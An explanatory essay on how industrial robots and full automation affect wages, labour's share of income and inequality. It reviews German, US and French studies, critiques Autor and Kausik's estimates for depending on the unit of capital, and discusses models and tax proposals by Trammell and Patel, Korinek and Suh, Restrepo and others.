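### Why the German results were different

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to data from 402 German counties for 1994 to 2014. It also used social security records to follow individual workers from job to job.

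They found that robots had no effect on total employment. Each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, roughly 275,000 in all, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Many of the new jobs were in local firms that serve other businesses.

Few of the manufacturing workers lost their jobs. Factories mostly hired fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead, and more of them went to college or university. Existing workers became more likely to stay at their plants, where many moved to better-paid, less routine tasks.

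Average earnings hardly changed, but the effects varied widely between workers. Workers who stayed at the same plant earned more, while those who had to move to another plant or industry, or leave manufacturing, lost significant earnings and did not easily recover them. Managers and technical scientists gained from robots, while machine operators were worse off. Having a degree made surprisingly little difference.

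In 2018, Dauth and colleagues reported worse results for pay than in their later study. They found that both wages and labour's share fell where robots spread, while productivity rose. The later study relies more on individual earnings, since a county's average wage can change merely because the mix of workers changes. If a factory stops hiring low-paid beginners, its average wage rises even though nobody has had a raise.

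The difference between Germany and the United States probably has more to do with employers and labour laws than with the robots. The displacement effect in Germany was about half the size of the American one and was concentrated in areas with weaker unions. German law makes it expensive to dismiss workers, which gives firms a reason to retrain them. Germany also had a large offsetting rise in service jobs, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo found only a weak productivity effect in the United States.

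Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across several countries and found that robots raised productivity without affecting total employment. Dauth and colleagues point out that total employment can stay the same when many jobs are lost and equally many are created. The Graetz and Michaels result therefore agrees with the German one, but cannot show whether robots displaced anyone.

Comparisons between firms can be even more misleading. A firm with growing orders may buy robots and hire people in the same year, so employment appears to rise with robot use. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found this pattern in French firms between 1994 and 2013. When they isolated robot exposure that was not caused by higher demand, they found that robots reduced employment and raised output per worker.

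All these studies describe machines that worked mostly in factories, especially car plants. The German outcome was fairly good because robots could not do the service jobs that young people took instead. If humanoids succeed in warehouses, shops and homes, factory workers displaced by robots will have fewer other jobs to move to, so the German experience may be too optimistic a guide.

### Autor and Kausik's argument that a lower share raises wages

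In January 2026, the economist David Autor and the independent researcher B. N. Kausik made a more hopeful argument. They argue that labour's share in rich countries is so high that a further fall caused by automation would raise the average wage.

They start from the formula for the wage. If λ is labour's share and *y* is output per hour, the wage is λ*y*. When λ rises slightly, the logarithm of the wage changes at this rate:

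1/λ + ∂ln *y*/∂λ

The first term is positive because workers receive a larger part of what they produce. The second term, the effect on output, is negative if a higher labour share means doing by hand what machines could do better. When λ is low, the first term can be larger, in which case a higher share raises the wage. Above some level of λ, the loss of output outweighs the gain, and a higher share lowers the wage.

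Autor and Kausik prove that the share λ that maximises the wage depends only on *k*, the amount of capital per hour of work. They assume constant returns to scale, so output per hour depends on *k* and λ but not on the size of the economy. Once *k* is fixed, only λ can change the wage. Under a further condition on how output responds to λ, only one value of λ maximises the wage.

The theorem does not reveal whether a country's actual share is above or below the maximum. To estimate that, Autor and Kausik use a standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. They simplify it to:

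ln *y* ≈ ln *A* + (1 − λ) ln *k* + ½ *x* λ(1 − λ)(ln *k*)²

Here *A* is total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of capital and labour, and *x* is (1 − σ)/σ. Fitting the formula to US data from 1954 to 2019 gives an estimate of 0.92 for σ. The other eleven countries each have too few years of data for a separate estimate, so their data from 1995 to 2021 are pooled, which gives 0.72.

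On these estimates, a 1% fall in labour's share, for example from 62% to 61.4%, raises the average US wage by 2.4%. A fall raises wages in all twelve countries, least in Italy and most in Denmark. An estimated 15.7% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019 came from the falling share, and most of the rest came from higher productivity and more capital. In the other countries, labour's share rose slightly, which reduced wage growth by an estimated amount equal to 6.1% of actual wage growth.

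### A problem with the units

The estimates depend on ln *k*, the logarithm of capital per hour of work, and its value depends on the unit of capital. If labour's share is 62%, the US result of 2.4% implies that ln *k* is about 5.2, which corresponds to $181 of capital per hour. In thousands of dollars, the same amount is 0.181, and its logarithm is −1.7.

Autor and Kausik do not report what happens in other units, but their own formula makes it possible to check. Under that formula, a 1% fall in labour's share raises the wage by this percentage:

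λ ln *k* × [1 − ½ *x*(1 − 2λ) ln *k*] − 1

The table applies it with λ at 0.62 and *x* at their US estimate of 0.087.

| Unit of capital | ln *k* | Effect on the wage of a 1% fall in labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 9.8 | +5.7% |
| Dollars | 5.2 | +2.4% |
| Thousands of dollars | −1.7 | −2.0% |

Every row describes the same economy, with the same machines, workers and output, so expressing the capital stock in thousands cannot reverse a real effect on wages.

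The source of the problem is easier to see when *x* is zero, which makes output per hour *A* × *k*^(1 − λ). Reducing labour's share from 62% to 61% then multiplies output by *k*^0.01. If output starts at $60 an hour, the wage starts at $37.20. With *k* at 181, output rises by 5.3% and the wage rises to $38.55, but with *k* at 0.181, output falls by 1.7% and the wage falls to $35.98.

Changing units usually doesn't affect the result, because *A* changes to compensate. But the size of that change depends on λ, and this calculation varies λ while keeping *A* fixed. The choice of unit for capital therefore determines the estimated rise in output when machines take over more work, even though the calculation is supposed to measure that rise.

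*x* might also change if Autor and Kausik fitted the formula to data in thousands of dollars, but a lower labour share would raise the US wage only if *x* were above about 9.5, more than a hundred times their estimate. An *x* that high would mean an elasticity of substitution below 0.1, far lower than the usual range.

The results for the other countries have the same weakness. Autor and Kausik convert all their capital figures to euros. If they had left Japan's in yen, ln *k* would have been 4.9 higher and the estimated benefit of a lower labour share much larger. The 15.7% of US wage growth comes from the same formula, so it is not reliable either. Errors in the estimated parts of US wage growth could cancel out, so the parts may be wrong even though they add up to within about 1% of the actual total.

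The theorem is still valid, since it holds for any given relationship between labour's share and output, but good evidence on that relationship is missing. The task model derives the relationship from the cost of a machine relative to a worker, which researchers can at least try to measure.

Wages and labour's share can move in opposite directions. American real wages rose between 1954 and 2019 while labour's share fell. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) finds no direct link between the two in computer simulations. In those simulations, labour's share depends mainly on capital per worker, and wages depend mainly on the economy's stock of knowledge.

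### When a lower share is bad news

Autor and Kausik would not regard every fall in labour's share as good for wages, even if their estimates were right. Their argument assumes competitive markets and a fall that comes from better technology or more capital. If firms use market power to take a larger part of income, workers lose, with no extra output to make up for it. In the earlier example, a rise in the markup from 1.02 to 1.19 cut labour's share from 64% to 55%, which would lower the wage by 14%.

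They also warn that average wages can rise while pay falls in some sectors. Because a small part of the population owns most capital, a falling labour share increases inequality of income and wealth even when wages rise. They compare this danger to the one facing mineral-rich countries, where a few people often control both the income and the government. Norway is their counterexample, because it puts its oil revenue into a public fund that benefits most citizens.

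### How well robots can substitute for people

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) gives another explanation of how wages can rise while labour's share falls. In its model, ordinary physical capital receives 33% of spending on inputs, and the rest is divided between labour and AI capital, which automates work. The wage depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital.

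When AI capital increases by 1%, the percentage change in the wage is:

0.67*s* − ρ*s*

The first part is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. AI capital's share of the combined income of labour and AI capital is *s*, which is 0.206 in the main version of the model. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital.

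The table shows what happens when AI capital grows by 10% while hours of work and ordinary capital stay the same. The model's main case is an elasticity of 2, and the other rows use the same formula and the same *s*. Output rises by about 1.4% in every row.

| Elasticity between labour and AI capital | Change in the wage | Change in labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4% | none |
| 2 | +0.35% | −1.0% |
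| 3 | about 0 | −1.4% |
| 10 | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Perfect substitutes | −0.7% | −2.1% |

Labour's share falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, but the wage falls only when the elasticity is above about 3.03. Between those two values, workers earn more despite getting a smaller share of national income, because national income is larger.

Wabenga Yango considers elasticities above 3 unrealistic, because estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour range from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates describe ordinary machines, which need people to operate them or do the work around them. If a general-purpose humanoid worked as advertised, it would be close to a perfect substitute for many workers, and the bottom rows of the table would apply to those workers. Other economists have assumed this kind of substitution in their models of automation from the start.

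The threshold of 3.03 also depends on the elasticity of substitution between ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, and the work that people and AI do. The main version of the model sets this elasticity at 1. In a more general version, the threshold is the elasticity divided by ordinary capital's share of 0.33.

| Elasticity between ordinary capital and all work | Elasticity between labour and AI capital above which the wage falls |
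|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |

With the last value, the model's main case, an elasticity of 2 between labour and AI capital, would lower the wage instead of raising it. Many estimates for the United States are close to 0.5, including Oberfield and Raval's for manufacturing. In a warehouse where every worker needs a loading bay and the number of bays is fixed, for example, robots would lower wages by competing with people for the bays as well as for the work. Building more bays would help wages recover, just as investment does in the task model.

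### The average wage and the pay of displaced workers

The simplest version of the task model has one wage for everybody, so all workers gain or lose together. In practice, the average wage can rise while the workers whom robots replace become poorer. Suppose 100 workers earn $60,000 each, and robots displace ten of them, who find other jobs at $40,000, a third less than before. If the remaining 90 get a 5% raise, to $63,000, the average wage still rises to $60,700.

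Automation can raise the average wage by putting low-paid people out of work, because the average counts only people with jobs. If the ten lowest-paid workers in a town lose their jobs and find no others, they drop out of the calculation and the town's average wage rises, even if nobody else's pay changes.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were immigrants, to measure how automation has changed their pay. Real wages grew less, or fell, in groups that had specialised in routine tasks in industries where automation was rapid. According to Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021), they calculated that the relative decline in these groups' wages accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980.

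The 50 to 70% figure refers to differences between groups, so it does not mean that automation lowered the average wage. The study measures automation partly by the fall in industries' labour shares, and that fall can have other causes.

Automation can also lower pay in the jobs that remain, because displaced workers compete for them, as Axios explains. If robots took over packing, for example, former packers might apply for cleaning jobs, which could lower cleaners' pay even if no robot could clean. Better-paid workers have mostly escaped this competition because machines could not do their tasks.

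*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models the wage gap between workers whom AI can replace and workers whose work complements it. In the model, both groups help to build AI. Because AI is a perfect substitute for the first group, it limits their wage. When AI becomes cheaper to produce, their pay falls relative to that of the second group.

In the simplest version of the model, the ratio of the two wages grows in proportion to:

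(AI productivity)^(1/*c*)

where *c* is the complementary workers' share of the labour cost of building AI. If *c* is 0.8, doubling AI productivity multiplies the pay ratio by about 2.4. If *c* is 0.5, it multiplies the ratio by four. This describes relative pay, so the wage of replaceable workers could still rise in absolute terms if output grew fast enough.

The pay ratio in this model does not depend on how many workers are in each group. Retraining would therefore help the people who switch, but it would not narrow the pay gap for those who stay. A 50-year-old warehouse worker may find switching much harder than the young Germans who went to university instead of working in a factory.

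## Would capital receive nearly all income if robots could do all work?

Capital could receive nearly all income if robots could do all work, but only if people also kept adding robots and spent little on services that only humans can provide. Even then, wages might rise. People often treat three claims about full automation as one, although each needs different assumptions.

| Claim | What has to happen | What could prevent it |
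|---|---|---|
| Labour's share falls towards zero | Machines can replace people in almost everything customers buy, including the making of machines, and owners keep adding more | Owners stop adding machines, or customers keep paying for human work |
| Wages fall | Machines take over tasks faster than investors can build them, or compete with people for land and energy | Slower automation, faster investment, or enough tasks that only people can do |
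| Workers become poorer | Wages fall by more than workers gain from savings and government payments | Widespread ownership of capital, or redistribution |

### How capital's share changes as capital grows

The first claim depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is the same at every level of capital and markets are competitive, then:

capital share ÷ labour share = (old capital share ÷ old labour share) × *g*^((σ − 1)/σ)

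Here *g* is the factor by which capital per worker has grown. Suppose capital's share starts at 40%, so the old ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and capital per worker rises tenfold. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the new ratio is 0.67 × 3.16, or 2.1. Capital's share is then 2.1/3.1, or 68%.

| Elasticity | Capital's new share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
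| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times as high | 1.9 times as high |
| Perfect substitutes | 87% | 4.6 times as high | the same |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital reduces owners' total income from it to a quarter of what it was. Most estimates of this elasticity for the United States are below one, which suggests that adding capital has so far limited capital's share of income.

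The wage does not fall in any row, because in this formula more capital alone never lowers it. If capital per worker rose a thousandfold at an elasticity of 2, capital would receive 95% of income, but the wage would be 13 times its starting level. Wages can fall only if technology changes so that machines can do work they could not do before.

### Why robots could end the old balance

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict this change. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so saving more lowered the return on capital and raised wages.

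Besides estimates of the elasticity, they point out that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. If capital could already expand output without more workers, each improvement in technology could permanently raise the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

Robots that could do all work, including building more robots, would remove this limit. A new robot would not need a worker to operate it, so robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

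This prediction is about shares of income more than wages. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a world with abundant capital in which machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute. They accept that people might still work in that world, and that wages might even be very high.

### Would capital's share reach 100%?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but says a rise to 70% needs much weaker assumptions than a rise to 100%. He describes two ways labour's share could reach zero: either machines become perfect substitutes for people, or the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one and capital grows without limit.

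Capital grows without limit only if its return always covers depreciation plus the return savers want. Suppose capital is worth three years' output and receives 40% of income, so it returns 13.3% a year before depreciation. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, the return falls towards 5.3% as capital grows. If capital loses 5% of its value each year and savers want 3%, they stop adding to it when the return reaches 8%. By then capital per worker has risen ninefold and capital's share of income is 67%.

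An elasticity above one is therefore not enough, because the machines also have to be very productive. Albrecht thinks rapid progress could make this harder by making old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, the hardware has to return more than 33% a year forever, so robots and the equipment they use would have to reproduce their own value about every three years. However, machines become obsolete because new ones are better, and better machines also earn more. Albrecht acknowledges that either effect could be larger.

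Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume a much higher return. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) In their fully automated economy, capital returns 50% a year and loses 10% of its value, and savers require 4%. Output grows at half of the remaining 36 points, or 18% a year. If capital lost 30% a year instead, growth would be 8%, so capital could still grow without limit. It is unknown whether real robots could return 50%.

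### Can robots build robots without people?

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show that labour's share can fall to zero even if capital and labour are poor substitutes within each industry. Low estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in today's industries therefore do not rule out this outcome.

Their main condition is self-replication: machines can produce robots at a limited cost without human labour. In their simplest example, if a robot does at most half as much work as a person, firms never automate anything and labour's share stays at 50%. If it does slightly more than half, robots can reproduce themselves, and labour's share falls towards zero if savers are patient enough for the economy to keep growing. The exact threshold depends on the example's assumptions, but the example shows how a small improvement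 in robots could completely change the long-run outcome.

If people remain essential to making robots, higher wages make robots more expensive, and firms have less reason to buy them. Ray and Mookherjee find that labour's share can then stay above zero permanently. Robots would not be self-replicating if people still had to mine the metals, repair the machines or design the next model, even if no one worked on the assembly line.

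Wages can grow without limit even as labour's share falls to zero, as long as income from capital grows faster. This happens if there are always some jobs in which people are very productive compared with robots, and workers can afford to retrain for them. Labour's share and wages can also move in opposite directions in other models, including the one by Autor and Kausik.

### Would people still pay for human work?

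Customers may want some services because a person provides them. *Discussion*, a reply by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) to work by the economist Pascual Restrepo, gives the example of athletes, whose struggle is much of what spectators pay for. It also notes that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer.

Even a small share of spending could support high wages. Suppose labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, all of it earned in human services, while output grows tenfold. For every $100 of original output, workers' total pay would rise from $60 to $100, an increase of two thirds.

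But these services would become expensive compared with everything robots make. Ray and Mookherjee find that labour's share still falls to zero if customers then spend an ever smaller part of their income on these services. Trammell and Patel add that this does not require machines to replace every performer, as long as customers accept a machine-made alternative. Customers might reject such an alternative to live sport, but live sport employs few people. Child care and nursing would matter much more, and nobody knows how many families would keep paying extra for a human once robots could do this work well.

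### Scarce land and energy

Robots also need land, materials and energy, whose supply is harder to increase. If any of these became scarce, the return on robots could fall until owners stopped adding them. That would limit robot owners' income but would not necessarily help workers, because the money could go to landowners instead, and income from land also counts as part of capital's share.

Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income today. But even a modest share can change what happens to wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, when a fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even in the slow automation scenario.

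Limits on energy and computing power could also leave some work for people. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, describes the writer Noah Smith's argument that these scarce resources would go to the most valuable tasks and people would do the rest, even if machines could do it better. This is a good reason to expect jobs to survive, but it doesn't establish how much they would pay.

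### What would human work be worth?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calculates what wages would be if computers and the machines they control could do all work and computing power kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, which continued economic growth requires, from supplementary work. Food, energy and deliveries are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

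Restrepo proves that machines would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, although some supplementary work might be left entirely to people. From then on, the wage for a job could not exceed the cost of having a machine do it. If a machine could do a carer's work for $12 an hour, including the cost of any extra work needed to make up for the missing human touch, a carer could not earn more than that.

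Labour's share would fall because the number of machines would grow while the number of people did not. If all human work is worth as much as the work of 100 machines, labour receives half of all income when there are 100 machines. It receives 10% when there are 900 and 1% when there are 9,900, although the wage is the same each time.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before computers could do any work. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as they did before and earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than their wages outside the zone, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already use everyone as productively as possible. Their wages outside must therefore be at least as high as their old wages.

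The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land and energy, its workers would have to compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument could then fail. Even if the argument holds, individual wages can fall, because the guarantee covers only total wages.

Thompson and colleagues also caution that the starting point has no automation. Today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work, so it is unclear whether going from today's economy to full automation would raise their pay.

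### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh's model includes those existing machines, and in it full automation makes wages collapse. Machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, and one unit of capital does as much as one worker in any task it can do. A worker earns more than a machine only if:

capital per worker > share of tasks machines can do ÷ share of tasks only people can do

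When machines can do 80% of tasks, there must be four units of capital per worker for people to work only in the other 20%. The requirement rises to 19 units at 95% and 99 units at 99%. If investors build machines too slowly, people have to work alongside machines in the same tasks, and their wage falls to what a machine earns.

The table gives the results of Korinek and Suh's four simulations.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
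|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AGI in five years | All tasks after five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but some remain for people | They collapse, then begin to recover around year nine |

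With the model's starting values, the collapse cuts the wage by 64%, from 1.40 to 0.50. Restrepo's guarantee would still hold, because it compares wages with their level before automation, and 0.50 is exactly what workers in the model would earn if machines could do nothing. But the guarantee would be little comfort to workers, who would earn far less than they do today with the help of machines.

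The last scenario is the most relevant to robots that can do much, but not all, of the work people do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI (2024)*, which summarises the simulations, notes that rapid automation can lower wages even if machines never take over all work. Wages recover once owners have invested in enough machines to make the remaining human work scarce again.

Two extensions of the model give workers better prospects. In the first, machines also automate research, and technology can improve fast enough for wages to rise again after the collapse. In the second, society reserves some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. If a government instead slowed automation to maximise wage growth, wages would keep rising, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

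Restrepo finds that the type of bottleneck determines how suddenly wages change. If the software is ready but computing power is scarce, firms automate and wages adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful but the software is missing, one breakthrough can cut the wages of a group of workers at once. Physical work is likely to resemble the first case while robots are scarce, because factories have to build each one. Once millions of robots were in use, a software update that let them do a new job could affect wages much more suddenly.

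### Who would own the robots?

Workers can become richer while their wages fall if they own enough capital. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $30,000 would need $300,000 in shares with a 10% return to make up the loss. Few workers own that much. Trammell and Patel report that, of the public company shares held by US households, the richest 1% of households own 54% and the poorest half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

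The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from zero, when everyone has the same amount, to one, when a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, US income would become as unequal as wealth, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest Gini coefficient ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

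Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise further. About half of the wealth of poorer Americans is in property, and an ordinary house gains little value from automation. The rich also save more and have better access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anyone can buy shares in Tesla, for instance, but Figure, another robot maker, is still private. If these differences in saving and returns persisted, the richest families would pull further ahead in each generation, with no rise in wages to offset it.

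Poor countries would also lose the advantage of cheap labour. They have grown by combining it with imported machines, but it would attract little investment if robots could do the same work anywhere.

### Would a tax on capital help?

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital that rises with wealth, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They accept that this would reduce saving and slow growth, but see almost no other way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax has to be global because robot factories could move easily. If an investor had capital in two countries and put all new money into the one with the lower tax, a return of 5% a year would give them twice as much capital there as in the other after about a decade. With a return of 100%, it would take less than a year.

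Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying the tax even if every country adopted it. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes 20% of capital income. Savers then invest less until capital is scarce enough to return 6.25% before tax. With an elasticity of one, a capital share of 40% and no depreciation, output and wages eventually fall by 14%. If workers earned $60 out of $100 of output before the tax, they would then earn about $52. The tax would raise about $7, so workers would be slightly worse off even if they received all of it.

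This objection is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. If labour's share were close to zero, workers would have little wage income left to lose and much to gain from sharing capital income. Savers might also accept lower returns than Albrecht assumes, in which case owners would bear more of the tax.

A tax on land would avoid the problem because owners cannot move land or produce less of it, but it could raise at most 5% of income if that is all natural resources receive. Another option is a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone. In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay saying that such a tax would not discourage saving, though it would not stop capital ownership from becoming more concentrated. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from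 it.

The best tax also depends on where the owners live. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which automation spreads and households earn persistently different returns on their wealth. In the model, a wealth tax reduces the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a basic income hardly changes it. But if foreigners own the AI, a wealth tax on residents misses them, and the country has to tax the licence fees sent abroad. Wossnig treats these results as comparisons between policies in the model, not as forecasts. They still matter to countries that import humanoids, because a robot in a local warehouse is easy to tax, but the profit on its software may go abroad.

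### What if robots could do only physical work?

Capital would be unlikely to receive nearly all income if robots could do only physical work. People would still design products, manage firms and write software, including the software for robots, so robots could not replicate themselves without human labour. The amount of office work people could do could also limit how much the robots added to output.

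Korinek and Suh's formulas and starting values give a rough idea of what would happen to wages. In the model, machines already do 61% of tasks. The table assumes that robots then take over the 46% of people's working time that Anthropic estimates is physical work. Output and wages start at 100.

| | Before | Robots do physical work, with the same capital | After investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 130 | 304 |
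| Wage | 100 | 49 | 270 |
| Labour's share | 66% | 25% | 58% |

The wage halves at first because all workers compete for the remaining tasks and the existing capital is spread over many more tasks. Once investors have built about four times as much capital, human work is scarce again and the wage is far above its starting level. Labour's share regains most of what it lost.

The model probably overstates the recovery. Its machines initially rent for about a ninth of the wage of a worker who does the same task, while Agility's quoted rent ranges from about half of a warehouse worker's cost to well above it. Costlier robots would add less output, so wages would rise less. The model also has only one kind of worker, so it leaves out the losses of warehouse workers who could not move to equally well-paid office jobs.

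The result also depends on people, rather than software, doing office work. If robots and software together took over 80% of today's working time, the wage would first fall to 36% of its starting level. Capital would then have to grow to about 2.6 times its original amount before the wage began to recover.
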